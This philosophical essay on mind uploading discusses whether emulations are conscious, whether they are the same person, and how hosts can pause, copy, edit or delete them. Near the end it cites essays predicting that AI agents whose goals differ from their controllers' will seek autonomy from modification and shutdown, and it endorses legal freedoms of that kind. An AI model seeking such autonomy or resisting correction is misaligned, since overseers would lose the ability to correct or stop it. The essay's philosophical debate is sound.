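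An upload can be intelligent whether or not it is conscious. If Ruth checks loads, plans her week and talks a contractor out of a bad idea, she has the abilities that make up intelligence. Seth allows that some kinds of intelligence might, in practice, need consciousness. But Ruth's success at checking loads would be evidence that she was conscious only after someone had shown that the task requires consciousness.

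Asking Ruth whether she is conscious wouldn't help much, because the original Ruth would have said yes, and a faithful emulation will say the same whether or not it is true. Chalmers points out that we have no "consciousness meter", and illustrates the limits of physical knowledge with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows everything about the physical processes of colour vision but doesn't know what it is like to see red.

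### The fading qualia argument

Chalmers nevertheless thinks that a good enough emulation would be conscious. His main argument is about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls it perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't require any particular material.

Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Robot has a silicon brain with the same functional organisation as Dave's, meaning its parts affect each other and respond to the world in the same ways. The argument is meant to show that absurd results follow if Robot isn't conscious.

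1. There is a series of possible brains between Dave's and Robot's, each with one more silicon neuron than the last. Every silicon neuron does exactly what the original did, so all these brains have the same organisation and produce the same behaviour.
2. Dave is vividly conscious and Robot isn't, so somewhere in the series consciousness either vanishes at a single step or fades over many.
3. It doesn't vanish at a single step. If it did, replacing one neuron would turn a vivid experience into none at all, and Chalmers thinks the laws of nature contain no other breaks like that.
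4. It doesn't fade. If it did, somebody halfway along, called Joe, would see pale pink where Dave sees bright red, and hear a distant rumble where Dave hears a roaring crowd. But Joe's brain works just as Dave's does, so he would say that the colours were dazzling, and believe it. He would be a rational, conscious person with nothing wrong with him who was completely mistaken about his own experience.
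5. So Robot is conscious after all.

Chalmers allows, at least for the sake of argument, that replacing one more neuron might make a very faint experience disappear. In step 3, he objects only to a vivid experience disappearing that way.

The argument applies only to perfect duplicates, and Seth reports several reasons to doubt that silicon could provide them. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, and a chip has no such chemicals to clear. If no chip can do everything a neuron does, the series can't begin. Any emulation of Ruth that a company could actually build would be approximate, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it. These doubts don't show that a perfect duplicate would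 lack consciousness.

The philosopher Ned Block objects to step 4 because he thinks the processes by which Joe examines his own experience are misfiring. Chalmers answers that Joe's brain functions as well as Dave's, but this matters only if a brain's health depends entirely on its functional organisation, which a biological theorist won't accept. People can also be badly wrong about their experience. In Anton syndrome, people who have lost their sight through brain damage insist that they can see. But they are a poor model for Joe because, unlike him, they walk into furniture.

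A functionalist can also ask why the original Ruth was right about her own experience. She said her coffee smelled good because of events in her brain, and the same pattern of events leads the emulation to say so too. If only the original was conscious, she and the emulation reached the same belief in the same way, but only she was right. That is possible, but it is a strange coincidence that a biological theory ought to explain.

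Chalmers expects most people to stop worrying once they have friends with partly silicon brains who behave normally. He is probably right, but those friends would behave normally whether or not they were conscious, so their behaviour could persuade people without being good evidence of consciousness.

### Could it be vague whether Joe is conscious?

Mogensen accepts, for the sake of argument, that conscious people are generally right about their own experience, but still resists the conclusion. Suppose Dave's experience of the game is a certain pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern keeps its shape, but it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is one of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which gold replaces the bronze, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze of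 Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

In the same way, it may be indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, although he definitely doesn't have a fainter one. If so, Dave's experience doesn't fade as Chalmers imagined. It doesn't vanish at an identifiable step either, because we can't truly say of any neuron that replacing it ended the experience. Joe may be wrong to insist that he is conscious, but he isn't a clear case of a conscious person who is wrong about his experience.

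Mogensen needs a second assumption, holism, to deal with a surgeon who replaces all the neurons for vision first. We might expect Joe to lose his sight but go on hearing the crowd. He would be a conscious man who hadn't noticed that he couldn't see, which is the sort of thing Chalmers finds incredible. Holism is the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. If holism is right, Joe's hearing can't stay clearly conscious while his sight goes.

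Chalmers accepts a form of holism, with caveats. Some people reject holism because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for seeing. But people may be unable to report such activity, which is also a reason to doubt that they are as reliable about their own experience as step 4 requires.

Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. On their view, there is one neuron whose replacement ends Dave's experience. Mogensen thinks this isn't absurd either. If you write out a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Experience might similarly go on presenting a vivid world until whatever carries it fails.

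All this is hard to believe if you think, as Chalmers and many other philosophers do, that there must always be a yes or no answer to whether someone is having an experience. But people evolved from single-celled organisms by small steps, and it would be surprising if consciousness had appeared all at once in one of those steps.

Mogensen shows that someone can deny that silicon can be conscious without believing anything absurd about Joe, but he doesn't show that the denial is correct. In the 2024 working-paper version, he reaches the fair and modest conclusion that we should be less confident that systems made of very different materials can be conscious. Chalmers can still say that nobody knows how neurons produce experience either, so our ignorance about silicon is no special reason to doubt that it can be conscious.

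### What an upload might lack

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He thinks the brain continually guesses what is causing the signals it receives, and that these guesses make up our experience. Some are about the outside world and others are about the body. Those about the body mainly serve to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. This would explain why emotions feel good or bad, while seeing a chair is mainly an experience of an object in a place.

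In Seth's view, an organism works to stay alive at every level, down to its individual cells. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but doesn't make itself. If experience arises from this activity, engineers may not be able to separate Ruth's mind from her living cells at any level and run it on something else. A simulated body wouldn't solve the problem, because a simulated stomach doesn't digest food.

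However, a process can begin as a way of staying alive and still work without life. Birds evolved flight because it helped them find food and escape predators, but aeroplanes fly without being alive. Seth would presumably reply that consciousness is more like digestion than flight, and nobody has settled which it is. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

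Seth's view is a reason to doubt that Ruth is conscious on the company's server. But he allows that a machine could be conscious if it is "in some relevant sense alive", whatever it is made of.

Integrated information theory, which grew out of work by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a different objection. On this theory, as Seth notes, consciousness depends on a system's cause-effect structure, not its functional organisation. Roughly, it depends on how far the system's physical parts constrain one another's past and future states as a single whole. The transistors in an ordinary computer have the same wiring whether they are running Ruth or a payroll program. Ruth's neurons exist there only as numbers, which processors fetch from memory, update and put back. Defenders of the theory therefore expect such a computer to have little or no consciousness, however well it emulates her.

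They can be more hopeful about a machine with a physical component for each neuron, connected as the neurons were. Chalmers treats silicon neurons inside the skull, and neurons whose processing goes by radio to a computer, as versions of the same procedure. But on integrated information theory, the first might preserve consciousness and the second might destroy it. We couldn't find out whether the theory was right by testing Ruth's behaviour, because she would behave the same way in both cases.

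Bekkers and Ciaunica go further than Seth. They call their position biological idealism and hold that experience is fundamental, not something matter produces. In their view, a living body that maintains itself is what a conscious subject looks like from outside. They distinguish felt experience from the more basic experience of living through something. A man who loses a toe under anaesthetic feels nothing at the time, but the loss still happens to him. They say felt experience depends on this more basic kind as waves depend on the pool they form in. On this view an AI is "at best a functional mimic", and the same reasoning applies to an upload.

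This rules out any machine that doesn't produce and maintain itself, including one with a silicon part for every neuron. An artificial organism that grew and repaired its own parts would be a harder case, because the requirement is self-production, not carbon. Bekkers and Ciaunica consider the objection that a machine might have felt experience without being alive. They reply that such experience would be so unlike ours that we would need another word for it. But if Ruth's simulated back really hurt, using another word wouldn't change that.

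Wang bases his argument on mortal computation, which is computation that can't outlive its hardware. He says it has to keep using energy and getting rid of waste, depends on the peculiarities of one physical system, and irreversibly runs down. Consciousness seems to share these features, since the brain uses much less energy in deep anaesthesia, every experience belongs to one particular subject, and consciousness fails in coma and degenerative disease. Wang concludes that consciousness is a mortal computation and that an upload on ordinary digital hardware wouldn't have it.

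These similarities are suggestive, but the three features aren't enough for consciousness, since an old car also burns fuel, has quirks that no other car shares and will one day stop for good. The fact that conscious brains have these features also doesn't show that consciousness needs them. Wang's argument allows that an artificial system with all three could be conscious, though he thinks its consciousness would belong to "it" and not to "me", which is a claim about survival.

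All four views count against Ruth being conscious on her present server, but the company couldn't meet all their requirements by buying better chips. A machine with one component per neuron might meet integrated information theory's requirements and still not be alive enough to be conscious on Seth's view.

### Optimising Ruth

Suppose the functionalists are right and Ruth wakes up conscious. Her emulation is expensive to run, so the company asks its programmers to speed up the code without changing what she says or does.

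The programmers start by skipping calculations whose results nothing uses, as ordinary software often does. Then they replace a group of 10,000 simulated neurons with a much smaller network trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They repeat this with larger groups. Eventually they might have a program that says "I'm conscious" at the right moments because it has learned what Ruth would say. The first change seems harmless, but by the last they seem to have removed everything that made us think she was conscious. Nobody has a principled way to say where they should have stopped.

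The fading qualia argument doesn't show that Ruth would stay conscious here, because it concerns replacements that keep the brain's organisation, and optimisation changes that organisation. Extending the argument to her case would require that she be badly mistaken about her experience if it faded as the programmers worked. But they might also have replaced the parts of her that noticed and believed things, leaving nobody to be mistaken and removing the absurdity in step 4.

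A better test would require Ruth's behaviour to stay the same in every situation she could face, not only in those she does face. Otherwise, if the company knew that nobody would ever ask about her eighth birthday, it could delete the memory and call the result equivalent. Even this stricter test wouldn't be enough if consciousness depends on how a system produces its behaviour. A gigantic table listing a response to every possible history of inputs would pass, but few people would expect it to feel anything.

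The usual reason for expecting an emulation to be conscious is that it reproduces the brain's causal processes. An optimised Ruth might reproduce hardly any of them, and might no longer even be an emulation. Some functionalists will say that nothing is lost, because Ruth is the pattern of her behaviour. A cautious company could allow only changes that left something in the program corresponding to each neuron and its connections. That would cost more, and neither Ruth nor her customers would complain if a competitor skipped this precaution.

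This worry is mainly one for functionalists. If Seth is right about what consciousness needs, Ruth had none to lose when the programmers began.

### What 67 experts thought

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which it defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

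The respondents' median estimate was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. They gave a 73% chance that somebody will eventually create one, with median estimates of 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. They thought brain simulations were the type of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be an AI system based on machine learning.

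The 90% figure is good evidence that many people who think about digital minds take them seriously, but weaker evidence that digital minds are possible. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups and people who had written about AI welfare, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. People who are sure that computers can't be conscious are less likely to make a career of studying digital minds.

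The respondents also can't check their judgement against past cases, because there are no confirmed digital minds. If most of them rely on functionalism, their 67 answers may add little evidence beyond the arguments for functionalism. Caviola and Saad also mention a separate survey in which AI researchers and the American public both gave 2050 as the median year by which there is an even chance that AI systems with subjective experience will exist. That agreement could mean the public is well informed, or that expertise doesn't yet help much with this question.

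### If nobody is there

Chalmers says that an upload without consciousness would have at best "a sort of zombified existence", with much less meaning and value than ours. If Ruth is like that, having the passwords to her own files would give her more control over what happened to her, and she might use it cleverly. But nobody on the server would be better off, and pausing her would not be cruel.

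*Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen, 2024) suggests that if getting what you want is good for you in itself, and a being can want things without being conscious, then things could go well or badly for an unconscious Ruth. She does act as if she wants to finish her bridge. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that a computer system could have welfare without experience, and it is hard to feel sorry for someone who feels nothing. But how well a life goes may not depend only on how it feels, and Caviola and Saad think their respondents may have underrated the arguments for this.

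Ruth's power would affect other people whether or not she was conscious. Running at a thousand times human speed, an unconscious Ruth could still take every engineering contract in the city and put human engineers out of work. If she is conscious and the company assumes that she isn't, the harm falls on her. The company might then delete her tired copies every evening, even though each of them had something to lose.

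## Does an uploaded intelligence have to be the same person?

People who want to upload usually expect to be better off afterwards. For that, the upload must do well, and it must also be them, or at least preserve whatever they care about in their own survival. Otherwise, uploading would benefit someone else.

On Tuesday evening a clinic sedates Ann, scans her brain without harming it, and starts two emulations from the scan, one on a server in Leeds and the other in Lyon. Assume that both emulations are accurate and conscious. On Wednesday morning three people wake up, one in Ann's body and two in simulated bedrooms, and all of them remember lying down in the scanner. The company in Leeds gives its emulation every password and runs it at 1,000 times human speed. Has the Ann who lay down on Tuesday gained any power?

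Leeds Ann is the same as Tuesday's Ann in the way two copies of a newspaper are the same. Philosophers call this qualitative identity. It isn't enough for survival, as Chalmers shows by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If somebody killed Chalmers, the twin's survival might be some consolation, but Chalmers would still be dead. Survival seems to need numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing.

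That is a problem in Ann's case, because Leeds Ann and Lyon Ann have equally good claims to be Tuesday's Ann. If both were numerically identical to her, they would be identical to each other, just as *y* = *z* if *x* = *y* and *x* = *z*. But Lyon Ann can be asleep while Leeds Ann is awake, so they are two people.

### If Ann is an animal

Many philosophers think a person survives as long as her memories, beliefs and character continue, with the later states depending on the earlier ones. They often add that there must be only one successor, to deal with cases like Ann's. Olson shows in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that this condition works badly. All three women continue Ann's psychology, so none of them is Ann, and a harmless scan has killed her. By the same rule, Martians who secretly scanned Olson's brain and ran the result would end his life in mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

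Closest-continuer theorists say instead that Ann is whoever most closely continues her afterwards. That is Clinic Ann, who has the same body as well as the same memories. But if the clinic had destroyed Ann's body and started only Leeds Ann, Leeds Ann would have been Ann. On this theory, whether Leeds Ann is Ann depends on what happened to somebody else in another building, which many people find hard to accept.

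Olson thinks these puzzles come from a deeper mistake. He holds that people are material things, most plausibly animals. A material thing can replace all its parts over time, as a human body nearly does, but not all at once, and it can't be sent as information, just as a shoe can't be sent by telegraph. If Ann is an animal, she woke up in the clinic. Leeds Ann and Lyon Ann are new people with false memories of her life, and Ann has gained nothing from their passwords. Olson must also accept that she would have died if the clinic had destroyed her body, however well the emulations turned out.

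Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, offers two cases against the view that survival requires the same body. In one, aliens tell Ann that a stroke will ruin her memory and intelligence within twelve hours. They can't prevent it, but they can make a replica of her with healthy arteries, and only one of the two bodies can survive. Most of the people Walker asked would rather save the replica. Walker stipulates that the choice is entirely selfish and that the person choosing would rather live with the stroke than die, so they can't be choosing death to spare their family.

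In the other case, we discover that aliens have replaced everybody's body with an exact duplicate every night. Walker expects us to conclude that we have lived for years, not that we were born this morning. We probably would carry on as usual, but that isn't strong evidence that we survive the replacement. A woman who believed she was a duplicate of her children's dead mother would still collect them from school, and might start to fear dying in her sleep. The stroke case is more persuasive, though Walker admits that it won't convince everyone.

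### If Ann is like a novel

Walker's own theory uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. A page may contain the word "the" twenty times, but English has only one word "the". The twenty are tokens of one type. Walker thinks personal identity involves both type and token. On Wednesday there are three tokens of the type Ann. Clinic Ann has the best claim to the flat because she is the same token as the woman who lay down on Tuesday. If the clinic had destroyed her body, Ann would have survived as a type but not as a token. Walker thinks this would be a real loss, but perhaps one worth accepting for immortality and a better mind.

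In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects. A fax machine sends instructions for printing another page, while the original stays where it is. Only information can travel this way, so a person can do so only if she is information. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if someone keeps a copy, but a painting is lost when the original burns, however good the copy is. Ann can be uploaded only if she is like a novel, in which case all three women are Ann and it makes no difference which came first.

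Goldwater takes no position on whether people are like novels. Most theories of personal identity assume they aren't, including the memory-based theories that might seem to favour uploading.

Enthusiasts for uploading often say that a person is a pattern. Gubrud, the critic in The New Atlantis, suspects that "pattern" is a scientific-sounding word for the soul. But Ann's pattern could be in both Leeds and Lyon, while her soul could go to only one of them because it is a particular thing.

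Olson raises a more serious objection to the view that people are patterns, which is that patterns can't change. If you move chairs from a square into a circle, you replace one pattern with another, and the square itself stays the same. People do change, for example when they fall asleep, so Olson concludes that they can't be patterns. Goldwater replies that abstract objects can change, as novels do when their authors revise them. He adds that physical copies can do things on an abstract object's behalf, much as a believer in souls can say "I run fast" even though only his body runs.

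The reply is ingenious, but Ann's three copies each revise themselves in a different direction. After a year, Leeds Ann has had 1,000 subjective years of experience, and she might have less in common with Clinic Ann than Clinic Ann has with her sister. If one type can include that much variety, it is hard to see what unites its tokens except their shared past. Leeds Ann could also become rich, which would give the type Ann a rich token, while Clinic Ann still couldn't pay her rent.

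### If Ann can split

Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity bases identity mainly on a shared past, so a mind can split into several descendants with equal standing. Wiley and Koene (2016) recommend this approach in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*. Under this theory, Leeds Ann is as much a continuation of Tuesday's Ann as Clinic Ann is, and Ann has gained power on one of three branches. Supporters must accept that having the original body gives Clinic Ann no special claim to be Ann. They must also explain how one person can continue as three without the three being identical to each other.

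One explanation is that people have parts in time as well as in space. Olson, who thinks this may be the best defence of uploading, compares people who split to railway lines that share a track and then diverge. On this view, three people shared one body in the scanner on Tuesday, and when Ann said she was nervous, all three said it. The view is logically consistent, but it makes the number of people in the room on Tuesday depend on how many emulations the clinic starts later.

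The philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this by arguing that numerical identity isn't what matters. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, and each half goes on thinking, with many of the original person's characteristics. It seems arbitrary to say that only one of the resulting people is the original, and they can't both be. Yet it would be strange to call the operation as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which he called relation R. One person can have this relation to several successors, and Ann has it to all three women. If Parfit is right, it isn't strictly true that Ann will be powerful, but she has the same kind of selfish reason to want passwords for Leeds Ann as to want a pay rise next year.

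Olson tests the claim that uploading preserves what matters with a thought experiment. Kidnappers are going to scan you harmlessly, start an emulation, and torture either the emulation or the person with your body. They let you choose which. If the claim is true, you should be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the emulation, and suspects that most people would agree.

Most people probably would. But if the kidnappers planned to destroy Ann's body during the scan and then torture Leeds Ann, I think many people in Ann's position would be frightened for themselves. Parfit assumed that what matters can't depend on what happens to a separate body. If he was right, at least one of these reactions is mistaken. Olson accepts that his own might be. Until now, everyone's future has come with their body, so we have had no practice separating the two when we fear for ourselves.

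Courts would have to decide how to treat replicas before philosophers agreed on whether a replica is the same person as the original. Walker imagines a law that treats every replica as a new person. A man could then murder his rival and step into a machine that destroys his body and makes a replica. The replica would be innocent because he was created after the murder. Walker takes this as a reason to prefer a psychological account of identity. It is a good reason to hold replicas responsible for what their originals did, but a legal rule can be useful without settling whether the original person survived.

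### Would it help to go slowly?

Instead of scanning Ann all at once, the clinic could replace 1% of her brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. After 100 months, or a little over eight years, none of the original tissue would be left. Chalmers thinks she would probably survive. She is plausibly still Ann after one month, and if each replacement preserves her identity, the whole series does. Anyone who disagrees has to say which replacement killed her. Each replacement could be as small as a single neuron, and if losing one neuron can kill a person, ordinary cell death might be killing us all the time.

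The best reply is that survival might come in degrees, so Ann could gradually stop existing even though no single replacement kills her. Chalmers asks why we should believe this, given that her stream of consciousness continues throughout. Ann will certainly say that she is still there, but that doesn't prove much. Gubrud points out that someone killed instantly by a bomb wouldn't notice dying either.

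Chalmers then imagines speeding up the process. If Ann survives replacement over years, she should survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to see why instant replacement would differ in principle. That suggests people could survive destructive uploading.

The case of Clinic Ann supports the opposite conclusion. Most people would say that Leeds Ann isn't Ann while Clinic Ann is alive. If so, destroying Clinic Ann's body shouldn't turn Leeds Ann into Ann. Chalmers finds both arguments suggestive but recognises that they can't both be sound. He leans towards the view that the person survives uploading, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading and calls gradual uploading the safest kind.

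Goldwater objects that gradual uploading isn't uploading. If you replace a letter's fibres one at a time, you still have one letter, and you haven't faxed it to anyone. Similarly, Ann could survive as a woman with a silicon brain without having been sent anywhere. Goldwater notes that the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci makes a similar criticism in a 2014 "counter-analysis" from the same book as Chalmers's essay. Whether the process is called uploading doesn't matter much, since Ann's mind would have changed substrates either way. But Pigliucci and Goldwater have found a real gap in the argument, because evidence that Ann can survive having her parts replaced isn't evidence that she can survive transmission.

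The gap is narrower if each replaced neuron's work is sent by radio to a computer. By the end, Ann's thinking happens in another building, although no one ever made a copy of her. Goldwater could say that her boundaries had stretched to include the computer, but that would mean replacing a person's parts can move that person a long way.

Wiley and Koene argue that gradual replacement has no advantage over scanning and copying. They compare both with instantaneous replacement, in which devices beside every neuron all take over at the same moment, and suppose that the three methods produce identical artificial brains.

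They first argue that distance doesn't distinguish replacement from copying. Copying may move a person across a room, but replacement also involves movement, because a device can't occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces. Each handover moves the neuron's work by 10 to 100 microns. Even at 10 microns each, the moves for 86 billion neurons add up to 860 kilometres. It would be odd if Ann could survive all those moves but not one of a few metres.

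Wiley and Koene then consider the speed of replacement. Replacing a brain in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day means replacing about a million a second. If slow replacement preserves identity and instantaneous replacement doesn't, then either there is a rate at which replacing one more neuron a second would cause the person to die instead of survive, or faster procedures produce someone who is only partly the original. They find no reason to believe either. They conclude that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy either both preserve identity or both fail to, and they think both preserve it.

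They are right about distance. Their argument about speed relies heavily on the finished brains being identical, but identical things can have different histories. Olson gives the example of an atom-for-atom replica of the Rosetta Stone, which is still a replica because somebody made it today. During gradual replacement, each new part works alongside old ones before those are removed, which doesn't happen when everything is replaced at once. That overlap might keep Ann in existence, and it could shrink as the process speeds up, without a sharp cutoff.

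Anyone in the room could see this overlap, although Wiley and Koene would call it an extra metaphysical property that nobody could detect. Nobody could detect whether survival depends on it. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out that gradual replacement is safer than instant uploading, but people who prefer it have to say what makes it safer. Olson doubts that anyone believes people can survive gradual but not instant uploading, but Wiley and Koene wrote their paper because they kept meeting people who believed this.

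### Agar's bet

Someone deciding whether to upload may not be able to settle any of this first, so Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, treats the decision as a bet. He calls it Searle's Wager after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them and so can't think. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, expects us to upload and become vastly more intelligent. Ann would face this bet if the clinic offered her a scan that destroys her brain.

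| | Kurzweil is right: the upload can think and is Ann | Searle is right: the upload can't think |
|---|---|---|
| Ann refuses | She lives, but gets only the enhancements a biological brain can take | She lives, and avoids death |
| Ann uploads | She lives longer, free of disease and far more intelligent | She is dead |

Agar argues that even someone who is 80% confident that Kurzweil is right should refuse to upload. Whether that follows depends on how much the person could gain or lose. Let *p* be the chance that Searle is right, *G* what Ann gains if uploading works, and *L* what she loses if it kills her. Uploading has the better expected result if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. In Agar's case *p* is 20%, so *G* has to be more than a quarter of *L*.

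Agar expects *L* to be enormous, because by the time uploading is possible, medicine may let people live for thousands of years in their own bodies. Suppose that only years of life count and that Ann would otherwise live another 1,000 years. She should upload only if success would give her more than 1,250. If she has terminal cancer and six months left, success would need to give her only more than seven and a half months. Agar accepts that a dying person might reasonably take the risk.

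At 1,000 times human speed, Leeds Ann lives through 1,250 subjective years in 15 months. If those years are worth as much as ordinary ones, even a healthy Ann might have a good reason to take the bet and upload.

In *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that a rule against doing anything that might cause death can't guide action, because too many actions might, including Ann's taxi ride to the clinic. This is a good reply to Agar's claim that anyone who isn't certain of Kurzweil's view should refuse to upload. But Agar also says that we must estimate the probabilities, and a one-in-five risk of death is much worse than the risk of a taxi ride. Levy adds that the chance of death is probably lower than Agar thinks. According to a post on IEET, Levy doesn't claim that uploading would be rational, only that the wager fails to show that it wouldn't be.

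Agar's table leaves out the possibility that the upload might think but not be Ann. If there is an 80% chance that it can think, and a 50% chance that a thinking upload would be her, her chance of surviving is 40%, and she would need the prospect of more than 2,500 years of life to justify giving up 1,000. A harmless scan would remove the risk of death, but Ann could then wake up in the clinic having gained nothing, unless she also survives in the emulations.

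The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. About 27% accepted or leaned towards survival and 54% towards death. The rest gave other answers, for example that the question was unclear or had no definite answer.

The earlier 2009 survey asked whether a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys them and builds a duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports that 38% favoured survival and 31% death. Among people who held a psychological view of identity, 67% favoured survival and 22% death. Among those who held a biological view, 12% favoured survival and 70% death. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) notes that in the later survey, people who thought they would survive teleportation also tended to think they would survive uploading.

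The greater pessimism about uploading makes sense, because a duplicate made of flesh is more obviously conscious than a program. Some of the 54% may think an upload would be nobody at all, so we can't tell from the figure how many think it would be somebody else. We also can't convert the survey results directly into odds for Agar's bet. But anyone who is sure they would survive should know that philosophers who disagree outnumber those who agree by two to one.

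### Cutting the runner

We can still find out whether Leeds Ann is independent of the brain she came from. If Clinic Ann dies, Leeds Ann will go on translating and will still know the door code to the flat. Olson, Walker and Parfit could all agree about that, but they would disagree about who was translating.

The test of independence doesn't require Leeds Ann to have run on Ann's brain. It is enough that the clinic built her mind by copying that brain's organisation and that she can use what Ann learned. This answers a possible objection, that calling the brain her past substrate assumes she is the same person as Ann. If she is a new person, she never ran on it, and Olson would add that her memories of Tuesday are false.

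Before telling Ann on Tuesday that she was going to be powerful, we would have to decide something like whether she and her upload would be one person or two. Strawberry plants send out runners, and a new plant takes root at the end of each. A gardener can find out whether the new plant can live without the old one by cutting the runner and waiting, without first deciding whether they were one plant or two.

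## Does running on hardware that others control take power from a mind?

Suppose the emulation on the server is conscious and is Ruth, the same engineer who signed the contract. She would still be running on somebody else's machine. The argument that this takes power from her has five steps.

1. Ruth runs on hardware that the company, her host, controls.
2. Whoever controls the hardware can pause, copy, edit or delete what runs on it.
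3. So the company can pause, copy, edit or delete Ruth.
4. A mind is in the power of anyone who can do these things to it at will.
5. So Ruth is in the company's power.

Before the scan, people could have killed Ruth or knocked her out, but nobody could have copied her or gone through her memories with an editing program.

The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, imagines how this could go. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, the first brain scan that anyone could run as a working mind. The scan comes from a graduate student, Miguel Acevedo, who tries to control how people use it. The courts rule that he has no right to, and copies spread around the world and do whatever work their operators give them. The file is popular partly because Acevedo was in a good mood on the day of the scan, so every copy wakes up cheerful and keen to help. The story illustrates how little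 the argument assumes about the host, since the operators need only the file and don't have to hate Acevedo or understand his brain. It isn't evidence that anyone would treat uploads like this.

### Could Ruth own the machine?

Step 1 is true of Ruth but needn't be true of every upload. She could save her wages and buy her own server. If she ran on a computer inside a robot body, interfering with her would be about as hard as it was before the scan, because someone would have to catch her first.

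Owning a server in a data centre would help less. Ruth needs to keep others out, which is one of the six abilities that make up control over a substrate, and owning the hardware doesn't give her that ability. Other people would have the key to the building and write the software updates. Hanson's self-destructing "skull" would stop a thief from reading her, but not from cutting off the electricity.

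Buying a server also protects only the Ruth who runs on it. If the company kept the original scan, it could start another Ruth with the same memories and the same weakness for flattery about her first bridge. Ruth could ask the company to delete the file, but she couldn't check that it had deleted every copy.

Ruth could try to avoid depending on any one host by running full copies of herself with several, which would make her much less likely to lose every copy. But each extra host could also abuse its copy. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1.99% with two hosts and about 9.6% with ten. She could instead split herself between the hosts so that none of them had a usable copy, but then any one of them could stop her.

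### Could she lock the company out?

Encryption weakens step 2. If Ruth's backup is encrypted and only she has the key, a thief who copies it can't read it. But an ordinary processor has to work on unencrypted data, so a host can read hers while she is running. Some chips have a sealed area that decrypts data only inside itself, but then Ruth has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. It is much slower than ordinary computing, and an emulation would already need a lot of computation.

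Suppose running Ruth's mind in encrypted form took little extra computation. The company couldn't read her thoughts or make a precise change to them. Without decrypting the file, it could still pause her by stopping the machine, delete her, copy the file and run both copies, or replace today's version with yesterday's. So even perfect encryption would take away only one of the four powers in step 2, and not quite all of that one, because the company could still erase a day of her memory by restoring yesterday's version.

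### Everyone depends on somebody

Step 4 looks too strong, because it seems to apply also to people with bodies. An anaesthetist can pause a patient's consciousness and could easily kill her. A few engineers control the water that a whole city drinks. We don't usually say that patients are in their anaesthetists' power in any sinister sense, because an anaesthetist who deliberately harmed a patient would probably lose her job and go to prison.

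The law could protect Ruth in the same way. It could forbid hosts to pause or edit an upload without consent, and give uploads the right to move to another host. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* argues that an entity's claim to legal freedoms should depend on what kind of mind it has, not on whether it is biological. This principle is easier to accept for Ruth than for the AI systems the essay discusses, because she had those freedoms until the day of the scan. Without them, she would be in much the same position as the AI agents in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, whose controllers could modify them or shut them down at any time. That essay predicts that such agents will look for some form of autonomy if their goals differ from their controllers', and an upload would have the same motive.

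If Ruth had enforceable rights, the company would still be able to delete her, but not at will. The argument therefore shows only that a hosted upload without such rights is at its host's mercy.

But laws deter people only from things they might be caught doing, and copying or editing Ruth is harder to catch than deleting or pausing her. If the company deletes her, her sister will notice that she has stopped writing. If it pauses her for a week, Ruth can check her sense of the date against her sister's emails.

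A kidnapped person is missing, and others can notice. Copying an uploaded person, such as Ruth, leaves the original unchanged. She wouldn't feel anything and her sister would keep getting her emails, while the copy could be working in another country within hours.

Silent editing is different from anything people can now do to each other. Drugs, threats and propaganda all change minds, but they work slowly and unreliably, and the victim or her friends often notice. If the company edited Ruth, she would have only her edited mind to check for changes. The company couldn't yet make many precise edits, because nobody knows which synapses do what, but it could manipulate her by restoring backups. Suppose Ruth refuses on Monday to approve an unsafe bridge. The company could restore Sunday's backup and ask again, changing its argument or offering an incentive each time she refuses. After a thousand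 tries it might find an approach that works, and Ruth would remember only the last conversation.

An outside inspector who kept a secure log of everything the server did could catch this. But the company could rehearse on a copy the inspector didn't know about, then give the official Ruth only the winning speech.

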